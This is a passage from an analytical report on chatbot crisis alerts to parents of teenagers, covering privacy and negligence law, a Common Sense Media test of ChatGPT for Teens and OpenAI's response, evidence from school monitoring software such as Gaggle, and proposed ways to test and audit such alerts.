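Flags do create some legal risk, because a company with hundreds of flags on one account can't claim, as one that never scanned could, that it didn't know about the danger. Alerts create another. Under a long-standing rule of American negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or people relied on the protection. A mother who stopped checking her daughter's phone because OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would alert her could argue that she relied on the alerts.

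But choosing not to detect crises now violates the law in New York and California, and a court may treat the violation as evidence of negligence. A company could also make every referral SB 243 requires and still lose a negligence case, because the statute states that its duties add to those under other laws.

A company is probably in the worst legal position if it detects a crisis, stores the flag and has no plan for responding. It can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what happens at each score level, recording why reviewers dismissed a flag and promising parents only what it can deliver. DLA Piper warns that Canada's published safety plans could show class-action lawyers how to build a case when a company's measures prove inadequate. This risk might tempt companies to write vague plans, so the commission should insist on specific ones.

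Legislators could protect companies from liability when they escalate in good faith. American states generally protect people who report suspected child abuse honestly but mistakenly, whereas a company that sends a false alert to a parent has no equally clear protection. A similar rule for parent alerts would make it easier for companies to act on uncertain evidence, though it should not protect companies whose reviews are careless.

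### Limits on reading and sharing a child's conversations

US privacy law for children mainly protects those under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services aimed at them to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. A company can collect a child's and a parent's contact details without prior consent if it uses them only to protect the child's safety. Parents can also ask to see what a company has collected from their child. A chatbot for ten-year-olds therefore can't promise to keep conversations private from parents, although OpenAI can refuse to give parents a 15-year-old's transcript. Companies also can't keep children's information indefinitely, so a running risk score can cover only a limited period.

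The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers disclose. Its emergency exception allows disclosure to the authorities but doesn't mention parents. To alert a parent, the company needs the teenager's consent, which she can give when she links her account. If the company wants to send an alert about messages she wrote before unlinking, the wording of her original consent should cover that. It isn't settled whether the Act applies to chatbots, because the company is in a sense the other party to the conversation.

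European law is stricter by default. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information as especially sensitive, and a flag that a child may be suicidal almost certainly qualifies. A company needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This exception could justify a call about a child who has stopped replying after an overdose, but it is a poor basis for scanning the other 998,500 teenagers in the worked example.

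Consent is difficult too. The age at which children can consent to an online service using their data ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the country, and younger children need a parent's permission. Consent must also be freely given, so it may not count if a company refuses to serve anyone who rejects scanning. Britain's Data Protection Act offers a clearer route through a safeguarding condition, which lets an organisation use health data without consent to protect a child from harm if asking for consent would defeat the purpose or isn't reasonable.

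These rules have already affected crisis detection. When Facebook extended its suicide scanning to most of the world in 2017, it left out the European Union. The version it introduced there in 2020 could hide posts and offer help, but didn't send posts to human reviewers. Meta's chatbot alerts began in four countries, none of them in the EU, and data protection law may be one reason.

The main law in American schools is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). If there is a significant threat to someone's health or safety, it lets a school share a pupil's records, without consent, with anyone who needs the information to protect that person. The school must record what the threat was. But parents can normally inspect their child's records, and a stored flag from monitoring software may well count as one. If a girl tells a school chatbot that her father hits her, he could later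 ask to read the report. The school should get legal advice before it files such a report with her ordinary records.

### When scanning becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A company that scans chats for its own reasons can normally pass what it finds to the police without raising a constitutional problem. This could change if the law requires the company to scan.

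In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that railway companies were acting for the government when they tested workers for alcohol and drugs under federal rules. This applied even to tests that the rules allowed but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The Court still upheld the tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents rather than gather evidence of crimes.

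Federal law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find but not to look for it, which avoids the problem of a company's scan being treated as a government search. New York's law does require companies to look for suicidal ideation. If such a scan also turned up a boy's plan to attack his school, and prosecutors used the chat against him, his lawyer could argue that the scan was a government search without a warrant. The argument would be fairly weak in New York, where the law requires only a referral to the user, and stronger under a law that required companies to scan and report to the police. If a court agreed, the main consequence would be that prosecutors might lose the evidence. Police could still enter a home to save a child whose life was in danger.

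The charter statement in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorizing a search must be reasonable and intrude on privacy no more than necessary. The government also emphasizes that the bill wouldn't require companies to monitor for all harmful content. But section 51 requires some scanning in practice, because a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal user without first detecting signs of risk in what she wrote. This scanning is easier to defend because it can be automatic and lead only to help inside the chat.

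Public schools are part of the state, so the Fourth Amendment applies to them directly, and a company that scans on a school's behalf may be acting as its agent. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their school district in 2025 over its use of the monitoring software Gaggle, arguing among other things that the monitoring was an unconstitutional search.

### Satisfying a duty to alert and a duty of confidentiality

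Nadia, a hypothetical 15-year-old in California, uses a counselling app that combines a chatbot with licensed therapists. State law lets children aged 12 and over consent to their own counselling if the professional thinks they are mature enough. Nadia consented to hers, and her therapist generally can't show her mother the records without Nadia's permission. One night Nadia tells the chatbot she is going to hurt herself. If SB 1119 covers the app, the operator must alert her mother, who may not know Nadia is in counselling.

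The app can largely satisfy both duties if, when Nadia signs up, it explains that a threat of self-harm is the one thing it will tell a parent about and asks her to agree to that exception. Therapists' confidentiality rules generally allow disclosures necessary to prevent serious harm, so the exception shouldn't surprise her therapist either.

The alert should state only that Nadia may be in danger tonight, that someone should stay with her, and how to get urgent help. The sender's name can reveal that she is in counselling, so the app could use a neutral company name. Her therapist's notes, her earlier chats and her reasons stay private. If her mother phones for more information, staff can discuss how to keep Nadia safe without describing what she has said in therapy.

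This doesn't work if Nadia has told her therapist that her mother is violent. Before launch, the app's operator should ask a lawyer whether the alert duty allows it to tell another adult or the child protection agency instead. If the answer is unclear, the therapist should contact someone who can protect Nadia that night and record why she didn't alert the mother. A regulator might still object, but it would struggle to argue that legislators meant to require sending a suicidal child's words to the person who hurts her.

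## Testing whether the system works

California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 243, so most of what the public knows about parent alerts still comes from people who open accounts posing as teenagers. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published an unusually detailed test of this kind, which OpenAI immediately disputed. American schools have monitored students' writing for much longer, and their experience is the best available guide to what happens after an alert.

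### More than a dozen new accounts and no alerts

The institute's testers opened more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with no chat history, gave each a teenager's age, linked each to a parent's account and kept the default settings. They played four invented teenagers. Amara, 14, is suicidal and has a violent father. Priya, 13, harms herself. Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, have eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and testers also played two of the characters for a full hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures.

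No alert arrived, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

The institute also ran two longer sets of prompts, each on a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named professional. The system sent two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. The system again sent two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on the relevant topic.

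Tech Times UK's headline figure of two alerts for 450 prompts is the wrong measure, because a parent whose daughter writes 50 desperate messages in an evening doesn't need 50 alerts. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions such as psychosis, for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts. The results from the new accounts are more worrying, because each account represented a separate child whose parent received no alert.

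### OpenAI's reply

*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. A representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI runs several checks on a parent's identity before linking the accounts, which can take hours. The representative didn't describe the checks but said they keep OpenAI from linking a teenager to the wrong adult.

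While reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI then added a warning about the delay to its help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced a timely alert, so the institute stood by its findings.

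Neither side seems to have published how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours when the testers started typing, which is the number that would help most. Even a few would count against the system. In the worked example with one million teenagers, the detector and reviewers together catch 85.5% of real crises. If ChatGPT did as well, the chance of missing three eligible accounts in a row would be 0.145³, or about 0.3%. The real chance would be higher, because the conversations followed similar scripts and a detector that misses one may well miss the others. OpenAI has the logs for these accounts, so it could give the count instead of saying "may".

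Some of the accounts may have been ineligible for another reason. OpenAI announced its eating disorder alerts on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, after the institute's second round of testing had begun on 25 August. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders. The institute doesn't date each conversation, but any that Vivian or Elise had before 10 September could not have produced an eating disorder alert.

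The activation delay is also a weak excuse for sending no alert at all. If Priya discloses self-harm at eight o'clock and the link becomes active at ten, OpenAI could alert her parent at ten. If the delay explains the institute's results, OpenAI apparently doesn't check what a teenager wrote while the link was pending. Parents are especially likely to link accounts on a night when they are already worried, so the company should keep any flags raised during the delay and act on them as soon as it can.

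BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* describes an earlier test on a linked account that also produced no alerts. BrightCanary sells a rival monitoring app, so this is weak evidence.

### Whether alerts depend on an account's history

The institute inferred that ChatGPT sends alerts based on what an account has discussed over weeks, not on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and mentions suicide once would get no more protection than the new accounts did. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), so many would never build up much history.

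A running risk score could work this way, but the institute's dates don't fit the theory well. Its first alert before the launch came three hours, not weeks, after the first crisis-level disclosure. Its picture of the later suicide alert is dated 28 August, three days after the second round began. Testers may have used that account earlier for something else, but they can't have spent weeks testing crises on it unless they started before the launch. The eating disorder alert is dated 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched those alerts on, so it came almost as early as possible.

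There are at least two other explanations. The accounts in the longer batteries had plenty of time for their links to become active, while some of the new ones did not. And the two alerts the institute pictured came from a paid account, but all the new accounts were free.

A fairly small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could link 60 accounts and wait two days for the activation delay to pass. Twenty accounts would have no chat history, 20 would have several weeks of homework chats, and 20 would have several weeks of sad conversations. Half of each group would be paid accounts. All 60 would then follow the same crisis script. If the institute is right, only the third group should reliably produce alerts. If the delay was the cause, all three should. With 20 accounts per group, the test would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between an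 alert rate of 80% and one of 30%.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

The institute also used 13-year-olds' accounts to send ChatGPT 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, both before and after the launch, and scored its replies.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
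| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Hotline referrals fell by about 20 prompts out of 201, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. Some topics changed much more than the average. Replies to prompts about depression named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

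As the institute acknowledges, these figures can't show that ChatGPT for Teens caused the changes, because the two rounds ran one after the other, from mid-July to mid-August and from late August to late September, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The institute also tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area, left out voice mode, and didn't measure how often its scorers agreed. The results are still decent evidence of what an American 13-year-old was likely to see in September.

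ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the institute's 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. A teenager who gets crisis resources every time she complains about concentrating may stop reading them, much as a parent can stop responding to false alerts.

OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger data showed more hotline resources appearing to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both findings could be correct. The institute measured the share of replies that named a hotline when the prompt called for help. The total number of hotline messages could rise without that share rising, if more teenagers used ChatGPT once school started or if it gave hotline numbers to more people who didn't need them. To answer the institute's finding, OpenAI would have to let clinicians label a sample of real conversations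 and publish how often a teenager who needed a referral got one.

Testing only the detector would miss other faults in the crisis conversations. ChatGPT told a tester with a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents. It interrupted a conversation about four sleepless nights and hearing voices to ask which of two answers the teenager preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating.

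### Thirteen-year-olds on adult accounts

The institute's accounts registered to 19-year-olds did not move to the teen version during the seven days of testing, even after testers said they were 13. OpenAI replied that its age prediction relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protections, though weaker ones than ChatGPT for Teens provides.

The test therefore shows that a child can say she is 13 and still be on an adult account a week later, but not that age prediction fails. Testers should repeat the experiment for at least three weeks and record the day each account changes.

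### Who paid for the test

The institute takes money from philanthropists and technology companies, including some whose products it rates, and says that funders have no influence over its results. Ortutay reports that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media, which would give the institute a reason to favor ChatGPT, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating. OpenAI saw the draft and could correct facts but had no say over the conclusions. A group that campaigns for children's safety can also benefit from alarming results. The best protection against both kinds of bias is to publish the scripts, the linking times and every reply.

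### What school monitoring has found

To spot suicidal pupils, schools short of money and staff have turned to monitoring software that runs in the background on school laptops and accounts, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). Gaggle monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. Its rival Bark covered more than 5 million in over 2,600 districts, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, and more than 7,000 schools or districts used GoGuardian in 2021. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored students online.

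There isn't excellent data on whether these systems work, even though they have had many users over many years. The companies don't publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from journalists who requested public records or watched school board meetings. The table draws on two Associated Press investigations: Bryan and Lurye (2025), *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, written with The Seattle Times, and Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. All four districts in the table used Gaggle.

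| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | School officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | One counsellor said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
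| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 to the school safety programme | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |

In Lawrence, precision was only a little over a third, even after Gaggle's human reviewers had removed most of the software's mistakes. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

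Gaggle's advertised false positive rate of under 1% could still be true if the company counts false alerts as a share of everything it scans. The Lawrence officials who judged the alerts may not have been clinicians, so they may have dismissed alerts about some pupils who needed help.

Differences in alert rates between districts are hard to interpret. Gaggle raised an alert about one in ten Vancouver students in a year. In Polk County, which has more than 100,000 students, the safety programme received about 125 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 800 students. Differences in how troubled the children are can't explain an 80-fold gap. The Polk officers probably heard only about the most serious cases, and the districts may have chosen different settings. Rates also varied within Vancouver. About one in four students at an arts school triggered an alert, including Bryn Foster, whom the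 principal called in over a mildly violent scene in a short story. A system that flags imaginative writing will burden some groups of children much more than others, and a district-wide average won't show this.

### Police and hospitals

About 14% of the Polk County alerts ended with an involuntary hospitalization under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities hold people for a mental health evaluation. By comparison, fewer than 2% of contacts with the 988 crisis line lead to a dispatch of emergency services. The comparison is unfair to the district if its officers saw only the most serious cases. But crisis line counsellors have usually talked to the person for some time before they decide to send help. Nobody has published what happened to the 72 hospitalized children, so outsiders can't tell how many needed to be in hospital.

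Some alerts bring in the police even when the child isn't suicidal. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that on Thursday "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software picked up the message. The state had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The police arrested her that morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a teachable moment.

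Patterson may be right, but the girl still went to jail. A company can't control how people respond to its alerts, so a fair test has to include what schools, parents and police do with them. Local laws can also suddenly change the result. Police contact doesn't seem to be rare. In the 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said that the police had contacted at least one student because of it. Several teachers may have had the same student in mind, so we can't tell from this figure how many students the police contacted.

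### Benefits and side effects

The alerts help some children. The Vancouver counsellor said families often hadn't known about a problem until the school told them. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been trafficked typed messages knowing that staff would read them. The former superintendent called this the student's way of asking for help.

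Other students had the opposite reaction. After she learned about Gaggle, Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. A school that counts only its alerts could mistake the resulting drop for an improvement in mental health.

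Stored alerts can also leak. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records about Gaggle's software, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, because anyone with the links could open Gaggle's screenshots without a password. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, and says the links have to work without a login before then so that staff can respond quickly at night. Any test of the alerts should therefore include their security, since links that open without a password can speed up a response but also expose a child's private writing.

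Durham, North Carolina, is a rare district that tried the software and gave it up. Most staff said in surveys that they found it helpful, but the school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. In Lawrence, Kansas, the dispute is in court. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it broke the state's open records law. The main lawsuit is still going on.

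### The claim of 5,790 lives saved

Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself and keeps the workings of its software secret.

A rough calculation suggests that the claim is far too high. About 1,700 Americans under 18 die by suicide in a typical year, and American public schools have about 50 million students. Gaggle monitors 6 million of them, so at the national rate, about 200 of those students would die by suicide each year.

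Claimed lives saved per year: 5,790 ÷ 6 = 965

Deaths the national rate predicts: 1,700 × 6 ÷ 50 ≈ 204

If the claim were true, Gaggle would have prevented nearly five times as many suicides each year as the national rate predicts among all its students. Even if schools with worse problems are more likely to buy the software, that would not explain the gap. The company most likely counts many alerts about serious suicidal thoughts as lives saved. Most young people who think about suicide, including many who have a plan, survive without any alert.

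In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or harms from this kind of software. The report drew partly on interviews with parents, advocates and school staff. According to K-12 Dive, some of them doubted the tools' accuracy and worried about the lack of oversight. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor, and nobody has tested which would have helped more students.

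### Scripted accounts

A company can start testing its alerts with scripted accounts, as the institute did, but should run these tests continually. It could run a small weekly drill covering every step from the flag to the alert on a phone, including at three in the morning and on public holidays, when a review team is most likely to be short-staffed. Testers should confirm that each link is active before they begin, and change one thing at a time.

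The scripts should also include harmless cases, such as a teenager who quotes a bleak lyric, writes a horror story or jokes about dying of boredom, none of which should cause an alert. They should also check that the system escalates the case of a child like Leo, whose father kicked him, to somebody other than the father. The company should set pass marks before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose ones it has met. For instance, it could require an alert within an hour for 90% of explicit disclosures and no alerts to a parent whom the child has described as violent.

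Testing with scripted crises takes up reviewers' time and could delay the review of a real child's conversation. At six minutes each, 60 test conversations would occupy one reviewer for a whole day. Outside testers should therefore spread out their tests and make sure somebody answers the phone number listed for the parent, so that nobody sends the police to an invented child's address. Companies could help by giving qualified testers written permission and a number to call if a test escalates too far.

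### Auditing chats that nobody flagged

Scripts cover only the situations their writers thought of. To find out what the detector misses in real use, clinicians have to read conversations it didn't flag, but a purely random sample is very inefficient. In the example with one million teenagers, the detector doesn't flag 988,665 of them in a given week, and 150 of those, or about one in 6,600, are in crisis. Clinicians would have to read a week of chats from about 66,000 teenagers to find ten missed crises, which would be expensive and a large invasion of privacy.

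A second, more sensitive language model can narrow the search. Suppose it picks out the most worrying 1% of the unflagged teenagers, about 9,900, and that this group includes 120 of the 150 missed crises. About one in 82 of them would be in a real crisis, so clinicians would find about 12 by reading the conversations of 1,000. They should also read a smaller random sample, because both models may miss the same things, such as new slang. It would make sense to add every unflagged conversation in which the chatbot gave a hotline number.

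Anyone who finds a live crisis during an audit has to act on it, so auditors should read chats soon after they happen, within a day if possible, and have a direct way to reach the review team.

### Measuring the time to an alert

Companies should measure the time from the child's first message that meets their criteria until an adult opens the alert, and they should include cases where no alert arrives. Suppose ten teenagers disclose a plan. Six parents see an alert within 40 minutes, one sees it after three days and three never get one. A company that looked only at the alerts it sent could say that 86% were seen within an hour, but only 60% of the teenagers had a parent who knew by then. Companies should publish the second figure, separately for days and nights.

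### Results by group

A system can work well on average but hardly work for some groups. The company should report missed crises and false alerts separately by age, sex, language and type of crisis. It should also check whether it sends more false alerts about teenagers who write fiction or who are gay or transgender. It shouldn't guess a teenager's sexuality from her chats, and it would be safer to use data from volunteers who describe themselves in a survey.

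Sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely for small groups. If the detector catches 45 of 50 crises among Spanish-speaking teenagers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. A company may need to combine several months of audits before it can say that the detector works equally well in two languages. Until then, it should publish the range along with the estimate.

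### Following up families

A follow-up study of parents is feasible. For *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, researchers worked with MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's phone and alerts the parents. The app sent parents an invitation to the study after a suicide alert, and 1,484 expressed interest. These parents had paid for a monitoring app, so they may react differently from parents who linked a ChatGPT account once and forgot about it. Nobody outside the company had validated the alerts, so the study can show how parents react to an alert but not whether the alert was right.

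An independent university team should run any follow-up of chatbot alerts, since few people would tell the company that its alert led to a beating. The team should ask about benefits and, just as directly, about harms such as police visits, hospital stays, confiscated phones and teenagers no longer confiding in anyone.

To find crises that produced no alert, researchers could ask teenagers admitted to hospital after self-harm, and their parents where appropriate, for permission to check whether the teenager had told a chatbot beforehand. If 40 out of 100 had, and the company had alerted the parents of only five, it could investigate why it missed the other 35. Their accounts might not have been linked to a parent's, they might have been using adult accounts, or a reviewer might have dismissed the flag.

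### A staggered rollout

To learn whether alerts prevent self-harm, which none of these tests can show, researchers need to compare similar teenagers with and without alerts. Companies usually release features gradually, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Teens. If OpenAI had randomly chosen which accounts got a new kind of alert first, the accounts still waiting would have served as a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

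When a company adds an improvement, such as a second contact, a phone call when nobody opens the alert, or alerts about psychosis, it could choose at random which families get it first. As Meta extends its alerts to new countries, it could choose at random which regions of each country get them first. Neither test would require switching off alerts that families already rely on, which would be hard to justify.

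The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 0.2% of teenagers with linked accounts go to hospital after harming themselves in a six-month period, and that a third of them told the chatbot beforehand. By the shares in the earlier coverage example, about 51% of the crises disclosed on linked accounts lead to a parent responding in a way that helps. If half of those responses prevent the injury, hospital visits for self-harm fall by

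⅓ × 0.51 × ½ ≈ 8.5%

To have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the company would need roughly two million teenagers with linked accounts, half with alerts and half still waiting for them. Only the largest companies could reach that number, and only if many more families link accounts than seems likely now.

Deaths are too rare to use as the main measure. At about seven suicides a year for every 100,000 teenagers, a million teenagers would have around 35 suicides in six months, and an 8.5% fall would mean three fewer. Chance alone could easily produce a difference several times as large in either direction. It will therefore be a long time before any chatbot company can count the lives it has saved.

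Self-harm injuries are a better hospital measure than visits for suicidal thoughts, because a successful alert should reduce injuries. Visits for suicidal thoughts should rise at first if alerts work as intended, since more parents will take suicidal children to a doctor. Researchers should write down their choice of measure before the rollout begins. They should also ask families, when they link their accounts, for permission to match those accounts with hospital records. An independent body should do the matching, without giving the company a child's medical history.

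A smaller company could measure more common outcomes instead, such as whether a parent knew about the crisis within a day, whether the teenager saw a professional within a month, and whether she disclosed again. These measures don't prove that alerts save lives, but a system that fails on them is very unlikely to save any.
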